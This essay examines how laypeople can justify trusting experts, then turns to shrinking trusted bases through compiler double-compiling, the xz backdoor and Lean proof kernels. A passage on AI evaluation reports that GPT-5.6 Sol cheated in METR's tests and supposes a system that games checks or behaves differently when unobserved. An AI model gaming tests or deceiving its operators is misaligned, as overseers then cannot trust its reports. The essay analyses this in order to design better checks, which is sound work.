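Both replies work better for ordinary conversation than for specialised claims. A person who has often found the station by following directions has evidence about directions, but neither that experience nor the toy under the piano gives much support to a report that an AI system does not deceive its operators. The local version does not depend on the global one, however, because evidence about a particular speaker can matter a great deal whichever general theory is correct. Goldman gives the example of someone sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed, who hears a man describe the make and colour of each passing car. The listener may have some right to believe him, whether or not that right comes from experience, but loses it on looking and seeing that the man is wearing a blindfold.

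### A novice and two experts

Goldman objects mainly to Hardwig's word "blind", which Hardwig first qualified with "at least partly" but soon used alone. Goldman takes it to imply that a lay person cannot be rationally justified in trusting an expert. That would bring back scepticism, because lay people would gain knowledge if they happened to trust the right experts but would have no good reason for choosing them. Burge's and Foley's principles don't help when experts contradict each other, because a hearer may start with a right to believe either expert but can't have a right to believe both.

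Goldman therefore considers a novice who has to choose between two rival experts. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or none worth using, and cannot learn enough in time. Scientists can judge colleagues partly by comparing the colleagues' opinions with their own, but the novice can't. A juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses is in a similar position, yet can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Similarly, Goldman thinks, a novice who lacks both experts' reasons may have other reasons to believe that one expert's are better. He lists five places to look:

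1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
2. agreement from other experts with one side or the other;
3. appraisals by "meta-experts", who judge the experts' expertise, including the degrees and posts that institutions have given them;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. the experts' track records.

### A dispute about nitrogen oxides

In an essay also called *Experts*, Grundmann describes a German dispute that makes a good test. The World Health Organization recommends a limit of 40 micrograms of nitrogen oxide per cubic metre of air. The limit is legally binding in the EU, which is why Germans were discussing bans on diesel cars in cities in 2018. At the end of that year, the German Society for Pneumology (lung medicine) published a position paper that drew on 400 scientific papers and argued that nitrogen oxides harm elderly and ill people even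 below the limit.

Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, wrote a reply that 113 other people signed, most of them doctors. He argued that smokers inhale concentrations a million times higher and would die within a few months if such small amounts were toxic. He also said the studies had confused correlation with causation. In January 2019 he met the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann on a television talk show. Köhler was quick-witted and his argument fit common sense, while Wichmann argued awkwardly and cited numbers and many studies. Both men were professors, and the audience did not know what to think.

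Köhler did slightly better in the argument, although Grundmann thinks viewers should have believed Wichmann. Goldman suggests that if one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves points unanswered, the best explanation may be that the first expert knows more. He treats speed and polish as much weaker signs, since coaching can produce them. But a novice can't easily distinguish a real answer from something that sounds like one. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, points out that a good coach would teach an expert to respond confidently to every objection, even those the expert couldn't answer. A careful viewer might have noticed that the society was talking about elderly and ill people while Köhler was talking about regular smokers, but how much this matters is a medical question.

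Both sides could claim that other experts agreed with them. Köhler had 113 signatures, and according to Grundmann, the overwhelming majority of scientific experts agreed with Wichmann. Goldman shows that additional experts count for little unless they would have been likely to notice a mistake, and a viewer would also have had to decide whom to count as an expert. Grundmann recognizes that using agreement among experts to identify the experts would be circular. He suggests that lay people begin by trusting science as an institution to use training, open competition and criticism to select people who are at least minimally competent. They can then follow the consensus among those people, but should stop if they learn that the selection has broken down, as it did under Lysenko in the Soviet Union.

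The two men's careers were a better guide to whom to believe than their titles, which didn't help. A viewer who looked them up on Wikipedia would have found that Wichmann was a renowned researcher still studying the toxic effects of nitrogen oxides. Köhler directed a hospital and had written a textbook on lung medicine, but had never done research on nitrogen oxides. This was probably the most helpful thing an ordinary viewer could have found out in ten minutes. The viewer would still have needed some judgement to see why research on nitrogen oxides should count for more here than a textbook on lung medicine.

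Interests can matter a lot. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias need not explain the whole gap, since companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well, but a reader would still want to know who paid. Grundmann mentions no such interest on either side of the German dispute. A suspicious viewer could have imagined one for each side, since carmakers would lose from driving bans and researchers need grants, but an imagined motive would not have been evidence about either man.

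Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence about experts. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's past answers, even though this seems to require expertise, because a question can be too hard for them at one time and easy later. In 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. Novices can also see that a repair or a medicine has worked without knowing why, and a doctor who repeatedly picks the right medicine from tens of thousands is unlikely to be guessing. Once novices have identified a few experts this way, those experts can train others or vouch for them.

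The harm from small amounts of nitrogen oxide would presumably appear as a slightly higher rate of illness in a large population. Viewers could not see this for themselves, as they could an eclipse. They could learn of it only from the sort of study that Köhler had rejected, so they lacked the source that Goldman considers best. A conscientious viewer could still have reached what Grundmann considers the right answer, mainly by finding out who worked on the subject and what other researchers thought. In doing so, the viewer would have trusted Wikipedia and the scientific community.

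### How much lay people can judge

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic about lay people than Goldman is. She argues that governments should base technical policies on good research and that citizens are supposed to be able to judge those policies, but most citizens cannot assess the research directly. Her solution is for them to assess the researchers instead, by finding out which experts are trustworthy and whether those experts agree. She applies her criteria to the claim that human activity is warming the planet, and concludes that using them is "easy" for anyone with an ordinary education and access to the Web.

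Anderson's criteria include a ranking of expertise, which Levy (2024) summarises in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. A person with a doctorate ranks above someone with only a first degree, an active researcher ranks higher still, and winners of major grants and awards come near the top. Anderson also asks whether experts are honest and responsible. Bad signs include misrepresenting opponents, selecting only favourable evidence and avoiding peer review. Guerrero's similar list includes repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it and claiming expertise outside one's own field.

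Many of these signs are easier to recognise than a mistake in a climate model. Yet Anderson also reports that surveys found a gap between public opinion and the scientific consensus on global warming. If it is easy to judge whom to trust, it is odd that so many people fail to do it. According to Levy, Anderson thinks people have the ability but other things discourage them from using it, and she recommends more dialogue across partisan divides.

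Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, offers a less hopeful explanation. "Expert" can mean someone whom society treats as an authority, or someone who is reliably right. Anyone can look up a person's status, but people with high status are sometimes misinformed, biased or lying. The hearer cares about reliability, but often can't check it without the expertise they lack. Worsnip observes that Anderson's criteria are largely about status. Someone can look up the same degrees and awards as everyone else and remain unconvinced, because they believe that scientific institutions favour researchers who affirm climate change.

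### Levy's objection that the criteria only extend trust

Levy turns this difficulty into a general argument against Goldman's project. He accepts that people respond to signs that a speaker is unreliable, citing psychological work by Paul Harris, and by Olivier Mascaro and Dan Sperber on children's vigilance towards deception. That ability gives Goldman's side some support, although a child who notices an unreliable speaker has a much easier task than a viewer choosing between professors. Levy also agrees that Goldman's five sources are the right things to consider, and that people do consider them. But he objects that people on both sides of a lasting dispute do so and reach opposite conclusions.

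People who reject the consensus on climate change usually know that experts agree, but they attribute the agreement to groupthink or political pressure. To answer them, a novice would have to judge whether climate scientists depend on one another too much. Some dependence is normal and healthy. A biologist accepts much of the theory of evolution from colleagues, and ignores whole lines of research because others have abandoned them. How far scientists should defer to one another differs from field to field, and Levy thinks that only someone who knows the field well can say when deference has gone too far. Citation counts have the same weakness as expert agreement, because a critic can say that insiders cite only one another.

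Credentials are no better in disputes of this kind, since both sides usually have some. Frederick Seitz, who helped to spread doubt about climate science, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Asking meta-experts only raises the question of which meta-experts to trust. Critics of climate science who are accused of serving their own interests can reply that scientists need grants and want prestige. The tobacco industry made its own interests harder to spot by funding research into real but rare causes of lung cancer. According to Levy, it takes expertise to see why this money corrupted research in a way that public funding for medical research does not.

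Levy accepts that track records help people choose between mechanics, at least for repairs. It is harder to know whether a mechanic was right that the brake pads needed replacing. In public disputes, experts may not even agree about the past. Researchers have estimated that the 2008 recession caused at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the OECD countries, but there is also evidence that overall mortality tends to fall during recessions. If experts can't settle what happened, a novice can hardly tell whose predictions were right. Levy adds that where a track record is plain to everyone, people have usually used it already and the dispute is over. The disputes that last are therefore mostly the ones in which track records don't help.

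Levy compares the novice with an expert who commits "epistemic trespassing", which means settling a question in someone else's field by one's own assessment of the evidence. An example is a specialist in the evolution of viruses who declares that lockdowns did more harm than good. Such judgements are usually unreliable, so learning that someone reached a conclusion by trespassing is a defeater for it. Levy argues that novices who use Goldman's criteria to decide a lasting dispute are doing much the same thing with even less training.

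Levy thinks that in practice people extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities will trust a professor at one of them, and someone who trusts a different set of institutions will trust the people those institutions endorse. Both may reason equally carefully, and if one of them ends up with false beliefs about the climate, the cause is usually whom they trusted at the start. The criteria mostly help people who already trust well. Levy admits that "trust well" may not be very useful advice, but he thinks it is correct. He would focus on changing people's surroundings so that the usual signs of trustworthiness more often match actual reliability. He compares this to the trade associations and laws that developed when buyers could no longer know their sellers personally.

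On this account, the viewer who looked up Köhler and Wichmann already trusted the scientific community and extended that trust to Wichmann, one of its members, without finding an independent reason to do so. Likewise, when an official believes an evaluator because a respected university recommends it, the official's chain of trust ends with the university instead of the evaluator.

### What a defender of Goldman can still say

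Levy seems to be right about disputes like the one over climate change, but these are a small part of what people rely on experts for. Most decisions about whom to rely on are more like choosing a mechanic, where people can often see for themselves whether an expert's advice worked, without extending trust from one authority to another. Similarly, an observer in Santa Fe in 2130 will be able to check the astronomers' prediction by looking at the sky on the right date, without having to trust astronomers. These cases show that evidence sometimes creates trust in an expert where there was none before.

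A defender could also trace extended trust back to cases of this kind. A person may trust an engineering school because its graduates' bridges stay up, and then trust a new graduate whose work they have never seen. Goldman describes this kind of inference. But success in one field is only modest evidence about another. Bridges that stay up are no reason to think that epidemiologists are right about nitrogen oxides, except perhaps as evidence that universities in general know how to train people.

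Levy's comparison with trespassing seems too strong in some cases. A viewer can ask whether Köhler has published on nitrogen oxides without trying to settle a medical question. The answer makes it somewhat less likely that he is the better guide, and such a weak reason can be useful even if it would never persuade a determined opponent. Goldman asked only whether a novice could reasonably give one expert more credence than another. He called his conclusions "decidedly mixed" and pointed out that a juror usually cannot look up an expert witness's record.

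Worsnip makes the related point that regarding experts as biased does not make it reasonable to ignore them without good evidence of the bias. He suggests that hypotheses according to which nearly all climate scientists are wrong may be too complicated to deserve much belief, and that many who deny climate change have more suspicious interests than those who affirm it. He also recommends that people examine the sources they like as critically as those they dislike. Levy would probably reply that judging which interests are more suspicious takes expertise too. That is sometimes true, but it seems implausible that a novice can never tell a researcher who needs grants in general from one whose funder needs a particular answer.

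The official has less evidence to go on than the mechanic's customer. If the evaluator says that a system does not deceive its operators, the claim becomes easy to check only if a deception later comes to light. If nobody had discovered the deceptions, an evaluator whom several systems had fooled could have the same clean record as one who was right every time. A good record at finding deliberately planted faults would be better evidence, because whoever planted them would already know the correct answers.

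### Experts with interests of their own

So far the novice has had to find out who knows more. Guerrero adds the problem that an expert may know the truth and have a reason not to tell it. He is interested in cases where both sides know which of them is the expert, and where their interests differ enough to give the novice some ground for suspicion. Patients and doctors are often in this position, as are clients and lawyers, voters and politicians, and drivers and mechanics. The problem arises whenever the novice has to take the possibility of dishonesty seriously, even if the expert is honest and the novice does not believe otherwise.

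Guerrero thinks this undermines the default entitlement to believe what one is told. Defenders of that entitlement usually restrict it to normal conditions, and have in mind something like a stranger giving directions. He suspects that people are in situations with mixed motives at least as often, perhaps most of the time, though he admits that nobody has good data on this. He argues that in those situations a hearer needs evidence about the speaker before believing what the speaker says.

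Guerrero distinguishes four things a novice has to find out: whether someone is an expert at all, whether they are more expert than a rival, whether they sincerely believe what they are saying, and whether this particular statement is likely to be true. Credentials can help with the first two but are very little help in judging sincerity. A record of correct predictions has the same limit, since an expert who predicts well can also be good at misleading people. Guerrero therefore thinks that a novice ideally needs evidence of both the expert's success and their integrity.

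Disclosure of interests has limited use. It can help when one expert has a conflict of interest and another does not. But if every mechanic earns money from repairs, learning that this one does too gives the driver no reason to choose another. An evaluator that wants more work from AI developers may be in a similar position. The official could look for an evaluator with fewer such ties, but if all evaluators depend on the developers for access, disclosing this in the report won't make its conclusions more reliable.

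Changing the expert's interests is a more promising approach. A lawyer who is paid only if the client wins has a reason to win. When people feared that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000, the Chinese airline officials responsible for preparing their airline's systems had to be on one of its flights at midnight. Guerrero says that such arrangements remove the need to rely on testimony more than they solve its problems, so they provide assurance rather than trust. They also need an outcome that everyone can observe, and they can backfire, as they have when executives whose pay depends on the share price committed fraud to raise it.

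Guerrero's own proposal is a public database of experts that lists their credentials, their successes and failures, and evidence about their integrity. People could challenge or confirm the entries. A court or a journalist could also choose experts from it at random, perhaps a hundred, to see how opinion was divided without anyone picking favourites. This would give novices much better evidence than they have now. But he says a neutral body would have to run the database and check the entries, and he worries about who would pay for it. Users would have to trust that body, so terminal trust would move to it. This might still be an improvement, because many people would have a reason to watch a single well-known body.

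### Whether scientists need to trust one another at all

Goldman and his critics ask when a person may believe an expert, while Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, asks whether scientists have to believe their colleagues at all. He defines trusting other scientists as being disposed to believe and act on the assumption that they have good reasons for what they report. He does not require the reports to be true, since he thinks truth is rare outside the mature branches of science. Relying on other scientists involves the weaker assumption that they can report on the basis of good reasons and are trying to. Their motive can be self-interest or habit.

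Machery's main illustration comes from baseball. Even the best hitters rarely get more than 350 hits in 1,000 at-bats, and Ty Cobb, who has the best career average, got 366. A manager who trusted Cobb to get a hit would be wrong most of the time, and a sensible manager would refuse to bet on it at even odds. But the manager still puts him in the team because he is able to hit and will try. Machery says the manager relies on the player without trusting him.

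Machery thinks reliance is justified when a person bases it on things that actually indicate ability and intention. A manager who picks players by their recent batting figures probably meets this condition, but one who goes by gut feeling or horoscopes probably doesn't. Raymond Domenech, who managed the French football team from 2004 to 2010, for example, admitted to consulting horoscopes.

The argument matters most when trust has failed. Machery quotes a senior scientist, Rosalind Coleman, who discovered that a postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory had been making up apparently groundbreaking data. After his exciting first results, she had stopped reviewing his original data because she wanted to believe the findings. If science requires trust, someone in her position must either give up research or keep trusting people when she has reason to think trust is unjustified. Machery offers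 a third option, "Rely on, and verify", in which she relies on colleagues who show real signs of competence and good intentions and keeps looking at their data.

This is sensible advice, but the fraud does not fit his definition of reliance very well. The postdoctoral researcher was not even trying to have good reasons for his results, so if Coleman had merely relied on him, she would still have assumed something false. Looking at the data would have protected her. Reliance leaves more room for this, because someone who only assumes that a colleague is trying has an obvious reason to check whether the colleague succeeded. Machery notes that in cases of scientific fraud, collaborators had rarely checked the fraudster's data.

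Machery insists that reliance and trust are different attitudes, not one attitude under two names, though he is happy to let people use the word "trust" as they like. When people hear that they should trust science, they take this to mean that scientists are doing well, which is very different from hearing that scientists often do poorly but are doing their best. He also appeals to ordinary usage, with the example of a lost hiker who gets directions from someone who isn't sure. The hiker may follow the directions but believes only that they might be right, and so will ask again on meeting somebody else.

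That seems a fair answer to the charge of renaming, but it makes the baseball comparison less apt. A scientific result may need every contribution to be sound, whereas a baseball team can win even if most of its players' attempts fail. Suppose a paper depends on the work of five colleagues who each have an 80% chance of having good reasons for what they report, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all five have good reasons is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The authors could suspend judgement about their own conclusion, and Machery says that reliance is compatible with suspending judgement about what other scientists assert. But if they want to believe the conclusion, they can't just assume that everyone tried. They need to check the parts or have evidence that their colleagues usually succeed.

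### The assumption that somebody is trying

Someone who relies on another person still assumes that the person is trying to be accurate, and may never have checked this. Coleman could test a colleague's competence by looking at past work, but intentions are harder to observe, because someone who is only pretending to be accurate may behave identically to someone who is trying to be for a long time. There is often good indirect evidence, such as openness with data, a willingness to report disappointing results and a career that would suffer from exposure. But much of this evidence also reaches people through others. For example, a laboratory head who reads a reference for a new researcher relies on the person who wrote it.

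Machery's condition for justified reliance also depends on whether the signs a person used really indicate competence and good intentions, which that person may be unable to confirm. He has made the final assumption smaller and easier to defend, but he has not removed it. This may not be a great problem with human colleagues, because most scientists probably try to have good reasons for what they say, and people have a lifetime's experience of judging one another's motives, even if they sometimes get them wrong.

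An AI system is a much harder case when the official wants to know about its aims. Suppose the official asks the system whether it deceives its operators, and it says no. To rely on that answer, in Machery's sense, is to assume that the system is trying to answer on the basis of good reasons. But the official is mostly trying to find out whether the system tries to answer honestly. With a human witness, the official could at least appeal to ordinary motives, such as fear of losing a job. It is unclear which of these motives, if any, have a counterpart in the system.

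A good record does not entirely solve this. If the system has answered thousands of checkable questions correctly, it can clearly answer such questions. Its record is also some evidence that it tries to answer correctly, but a system that aimed only to pass tests might have the same record on every question that people could check. This possibility is plausible, given that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests.

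The official could ignore the question of trying and judge the system as one would a thermometer, only by how often it has been right. This would be reasonable if the system behaved the same way whether or not anyone could check its answers. A system with the wrong aims might not, so the official needs evidence about this beyond the system's own assurances. People could provide it by monitoring the system when it has no sign of being monitored, or by studying its internal workings. The official would then have to decide whether to rely on those people, but could at least use ordinary evidence about human competence and motives. Without evidence about the system's unchecked behavior, the official can still use it for work that somebody can check before anything depends on it, much as the hiker can follow uncertain directions as far as the next person on the path.

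## The view that checking can shrink what must be trusted

An official who can check an AI system's work before anything depends on it has less need to know whether the system is honest. Some software engineers, and some mathematicians who use computers to check proofs, have made this a general policy. They accept that some trust will always be necessary, but they try to make as little as possible depend on it. The parts of a system that must work correctly for its guarantees to hold are called the trusted base. Ideally it is small enough for one person to examine, and public, so that people with no ties to one another can examine it.

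People who hold this view don't have to decide whether trust or evidence comes first. If the last thing left to trust is a few hundred bytes of code that anyone can read, it hardly matters whether the official has a right to trust it before checking.

### A flaw that the source code does not show

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler translates it into an executable, a long string of numbers that a computer can run but that people can read only with great effort. Someone checking whether a program is safe will therefore usually read the source. In his prize lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in three stages why reading the source is not enough.

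He began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Writing one is a well-known puzzle for students, and the program can contain any amount of extra material, which it also prints.

Next, he showed that a compiler can contain information that its source code lacks. Compilers are often written in the language they translate. Suppose a programmer wants the symbol \v to stand for the vertical tab character. The first time, the programmer has to write in the compiler's source that \v means character number 11. Once that source has been compiled, the programmer can replace the number with \v, because the new compiler already translates \v correctly. The number 11 no longer appears in the source, but each later compiler gets it from the compiler used to build it.

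Thompson then used this trick to hide a back door in the Unix login program. He changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled that program, it added code that accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this change, so he added a second one, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled itself. He could then compile this version once, install the executable and delete both changes from the source. The source of both programs was then clean, but any compiler built from the clean source with that executable still added the back door.

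Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this rules out trusting any software, since nobody creates their own compiler, operating system and processor. His argument supports the narrower conclusion that people can learn what a program does from its source only if the executable matches that source, and that they can't confirm the match by using the compiler they suspect.

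### Compiling everything twice

For many years, people assumed that nothing could be done about Thompson's attack. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a defence from a few sentences by Henry Spencer, and called it diverse double-compiling. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gives a general version. The simplest case is a compiler, A, that somebody produced by running an earlier copy of A on A's own source code. To test it, a suspicious user takes these steps:

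1. Compile A's source with A, and confirm that the result is identical to A.
2. Find a second compiler, T, preferably one with a different origin, and use it to compile A's source. Call the result B.
3. Use B to compile A's source again. Call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

A and B will normally look different, because T has its own way of translating. But they are translations of the same source, so they should behave the same way, which for compilers means turning the same source code into the same executable. Given A's source, B should therefore produce exactly what A produces, which is another copy of A. If A contained Thompson's flaw, B would not, because the flaw is not in the source. C would not contain it either, so C would not match A.

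If A and C match, the source accurately represents the executable. Wheeler proved this formally and tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one with a deliberate malicious flaw. An attacker can defeat the method only by making one of the proof's assumptions false. The compiler under test must always give the same output for the same input. T must be able to compile the source and must not contain a flaw that affects this test. The user also has to trust the machine and the tools that run the test.

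*David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* argues that the user has done more than move their trust from compiler A to compiler T, because an attacker now has to corrupt both, in ways that fit together. The defender can choose T after the attack has taken place, and can even write it. T doesn't have to be a good compiler, and could even be malicious in other respects. This argument seems good as long as A and T don't share a weakness.

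A match does not show that the source is harmless. In 2016, people discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding usage-reporting code to other people's programs. Wheeler says his method would not typically detect something like that. Somebody still has to read the source, but programmers know how to do that.

When Wheeler announced the dissertation on a mailing list, Evron (2009) replied that the same worry goes up and down the chain until "you take something on blind faith". Wheeler responded that "compiler" can cover many other components, which people can then test in the same way. This works less well for processors, because comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files, and the firms that design and make chips often have no legal right to see what all the parts contain. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a form of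 processor sabotage that a single employee at a chip factory could carry out. Evron was right that the chain ends somewhere, but "blind" is too strong for someone who has repeated the test on several unrelated machines and would stop trusting them if the results differed.

### An operating system from 357 bytes

Double-compiling checks an existing large executable. Programmers who work on "bootstrappable" builds try to avoid needing one. In 2023, Janneke Nieuwenhuizen and Ludovic Courtès announced that GNU Guix, a free operating system with more than 22,000 packages, could build its packages from source code starting with a 357-byte program.

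That program only reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, skips comments, and writes out the corresponding bytes. This is enough to produce a slightly more capable translator, which can produce a better one, and so on up to a simple C compiler and eventually GCC. People can read the source at every stage. An expert could probably check all 357 bytes of the first program by hand in an afternoon, but nobody could do that for a modern compiler.

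That number doesn't include the whole trusted base. The build runs on an existing processor and Linux kernel, and a prebuilt copy of another program, Guile, carries out the build instructions.

Other programmers have checked a later stage of the same process, a small compiler called GNU Mes. They built it on three different operating systems with three versions of GCC and got identical executables. This check requires a reproducible build, meaning that the same source always gives the same bits. Wheeler calls this an awesome application of his method, but adds that the increase in confidence is limited because all three systems used GCC and shared many other components.

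### Harm that a faithful copy would contain

Reproducible and bootstrappable builds show that an executable matches its source. In 2024, attackers bypassed this check by using someone the project trusted to publish the source.

Most Linux systems include xz, a set of tools for compressing files. Somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful fixes in 2021. The maintainer, Lasse Collin, was short of time, and several accounts that may have belonged to accomplices were pressing him to hand over work. He made Jia Tan a co-maintainer. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a back door that would have let its owner run commands on certain computers that accept remote logins. The harmful code was disguised as test data, and a script in the release files unpacked it during the build.

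Anyone who faithfully rebuilt those releases would have reproduced the back door, and two people who compared their results would have found them identical. Double-compiling would have correctly shown that nothing was wrong with the compiler. The only discrepancy was that the script was in the release files but not in the project's public record of its source code, so someone who compared the two might have noticed it.

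Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the attack in March 2024 because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He could trace the delay to xz partly because the code was open to inspection. But everyone else had been able to inspect it for weeks, and some test versions of Linux had already included it. Opening a trusted base to inspection therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked it.

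Jia Tan also had more than two years of sound public work, the kind of track record that Goldman recommends as evidence. The record correctly showed that Jia Tan was competent. But the assumption that Jia Tan was trying to help was false, and no test of whether the source matches the executable could have revealed that.

### Every proof through one small program

In mathematics, checking a contribution may not require assuming anything about the contributor's intentions. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, lets people write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that every proof has to pass the kernel, a small program at Lean's centre, before Lean's users accept it.

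The kernel receives a proof as a detailed record in which each step applies one of a fixed list of logical rules. If a step uses "A implies B" and A to conclude B, the kernel checks that the proof has established both, and that both A's are exactly the same. The check doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof. Mathematicians rarely write such records by hand, and let other parts of Lean fill in the details. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says that these other parts are untrusted by design, because someone who wanted to submit a false proof could bypass them. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, concludes that the kernel must be able to reject bad input without their help.

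A person who accepts a theorem on this basis still trusts several things:

- the kernel, along with the compiler and other software needed to run it, which brings back Thompson's problem;
- the axioms, meaning the assumptions that Lean takes as given, and its rules of logic;
- the computer's hardware;
- the match between the formal statement that Lean checked and the theorem that people have in mind.

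Neither the proof nor its author has to be trusted. This greatly reduces what must be taken on trust when the author is an AI system that may be unreliable or worse, and when the proof is too long for anyone to read.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles first presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took about a year to repair, partly with help from his former student Richard Taylor. The correct proof appeared in 1995 and was 129 pages long.

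In August 2026, dozens of copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the proof is 13 million lines long and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. The only human contribution to the mathematics came from one researcher, who occasionally told the copies what to do next. Lean accepted the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and another program confirmed that the statement proved was the same as the one in Mathlib, Lean's main public library of mathematics.

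Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was leading a multi-year project to do the same thing, agreed that the result proves the theorem with no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. That seems fair, since nobody seriously doubted Wiles's theorem, but we do learn something about checking. About 7% of the substantial lines in the final proof came from early attempts that had failed because the agents lost track of what they were doing. A human reader would have been suspicious of a proof with this history, but the history has no bearing on whether the proof is correct.

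However, checking so long a proof takes a powerful computer. Buzzard's own ran out of memory when he tried. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, says that he told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and he succeeded. The independent check therefore ran on equipment from the company whose work he was checking. There is no reason to suspect anything, and the proof is public, so people with big enough machines can repeat the test. But a small trusted base does not make a proof easy to check, and fairly few people can check this one.

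The second large proof of 2026 did expose errors. A finite group describes the symmetries of some object, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Simple groups cannot be broken down further, and a theorem sorts all the finite ones into several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The theorem's original proof covers roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. It is an extreme case of what Hardwig described, because hardly anyone could claim to have checked all of it.

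The company Axiom Math produced a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days, with staff directing dozens of AI agents. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 43.1 million lines of code and many problems in the published articles. Most were small, such as misprints, errors in tables or missing conditions, but 34 were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) says that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, avoids the problem by taking a different route.

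Mathematicians had relied on the classification for decades. Their trust was reasonable, and the classification turned out to be correct, even though some of the published reasons for it were defective. Probably no one would have found all these errors by reading.

OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and more than half came with no Lean code, so readers have to check those in the traditional way, without a kernel. Three of them have already been retracted over a sign error. Three out of roughly 400 is not many, but nobody knows how many more mistakes readers will find or how long it will take. Buzzard says that checking AI-written mathematics is extremely laborious for people. Its advantage over a kernel check is that an expert who works through an argument comes to understand why the theorem is true, and may notice if it is not quite the theorem the paper was supposed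 to prove.

### Mistakes in the checker

A wrong proof can pass only if something in the trusted base fails. In the summer of 2026, parts of Lean's trusted base failed several times, and AI systems helped discover most of these failures.

On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Mathematicians have searched for a counterexample for decades without success. Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's apparent disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in a different programming language.

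On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan traced the disproof to a bug in the kernel and reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a kernel that accepts one will accept any theorem. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. According to de Moura, the kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but the week-old copy that Kumar used had an unrelated bug, which Bailey's project had already fixed. The part of the false proof that the kernel didn't check contained an expression that the old nanoda would accept.

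People probably found this bug so quickly because the result was so surprising. A false proof of something everyone already believed would have attracted much less attention.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compared storing detailed proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. He also argued that Lean's kernel does too much. It has built-in rules for complicated definitions, whereas systems such as Isabelle construct these definitions from a few basic principles outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a contradiction. He admits that Isabelle has had such bugs too, and thinks that two related systems, HOL Light and HOL4, are the best choice for someone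 who cares mainly about soundness.

Paulson's second argument is essentially the case for a small trusted base, and it looks strong. His first needed qualifying two days later, when de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, all of which nanoda caught. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from published false proofs, but they show that a second checker can stop errors that get past the first.

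Lean's developers have also tried to eliminate this kind of mistake by proving things about the checkers. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes Mario Carneiro's effort to verify a checker, reports that the work had already exposed one bug. In October 2026, Lean began to include con-leche, a new kernel with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote both under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains what must still be trusted. The official kernel checked the proof, and the proof assumes that a standard version of set theory is consistent. (Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so some assumption has to remain.) The compiler that turns con-leche into an executable could also have bugs. To guard against these, Breitner had an AI system translate con-leche into another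 language, with a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. Like Wheeler, he relies on two compilers being unlikely to have the same fault.

Mathematicians soon used the new kernel, con-leche, to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

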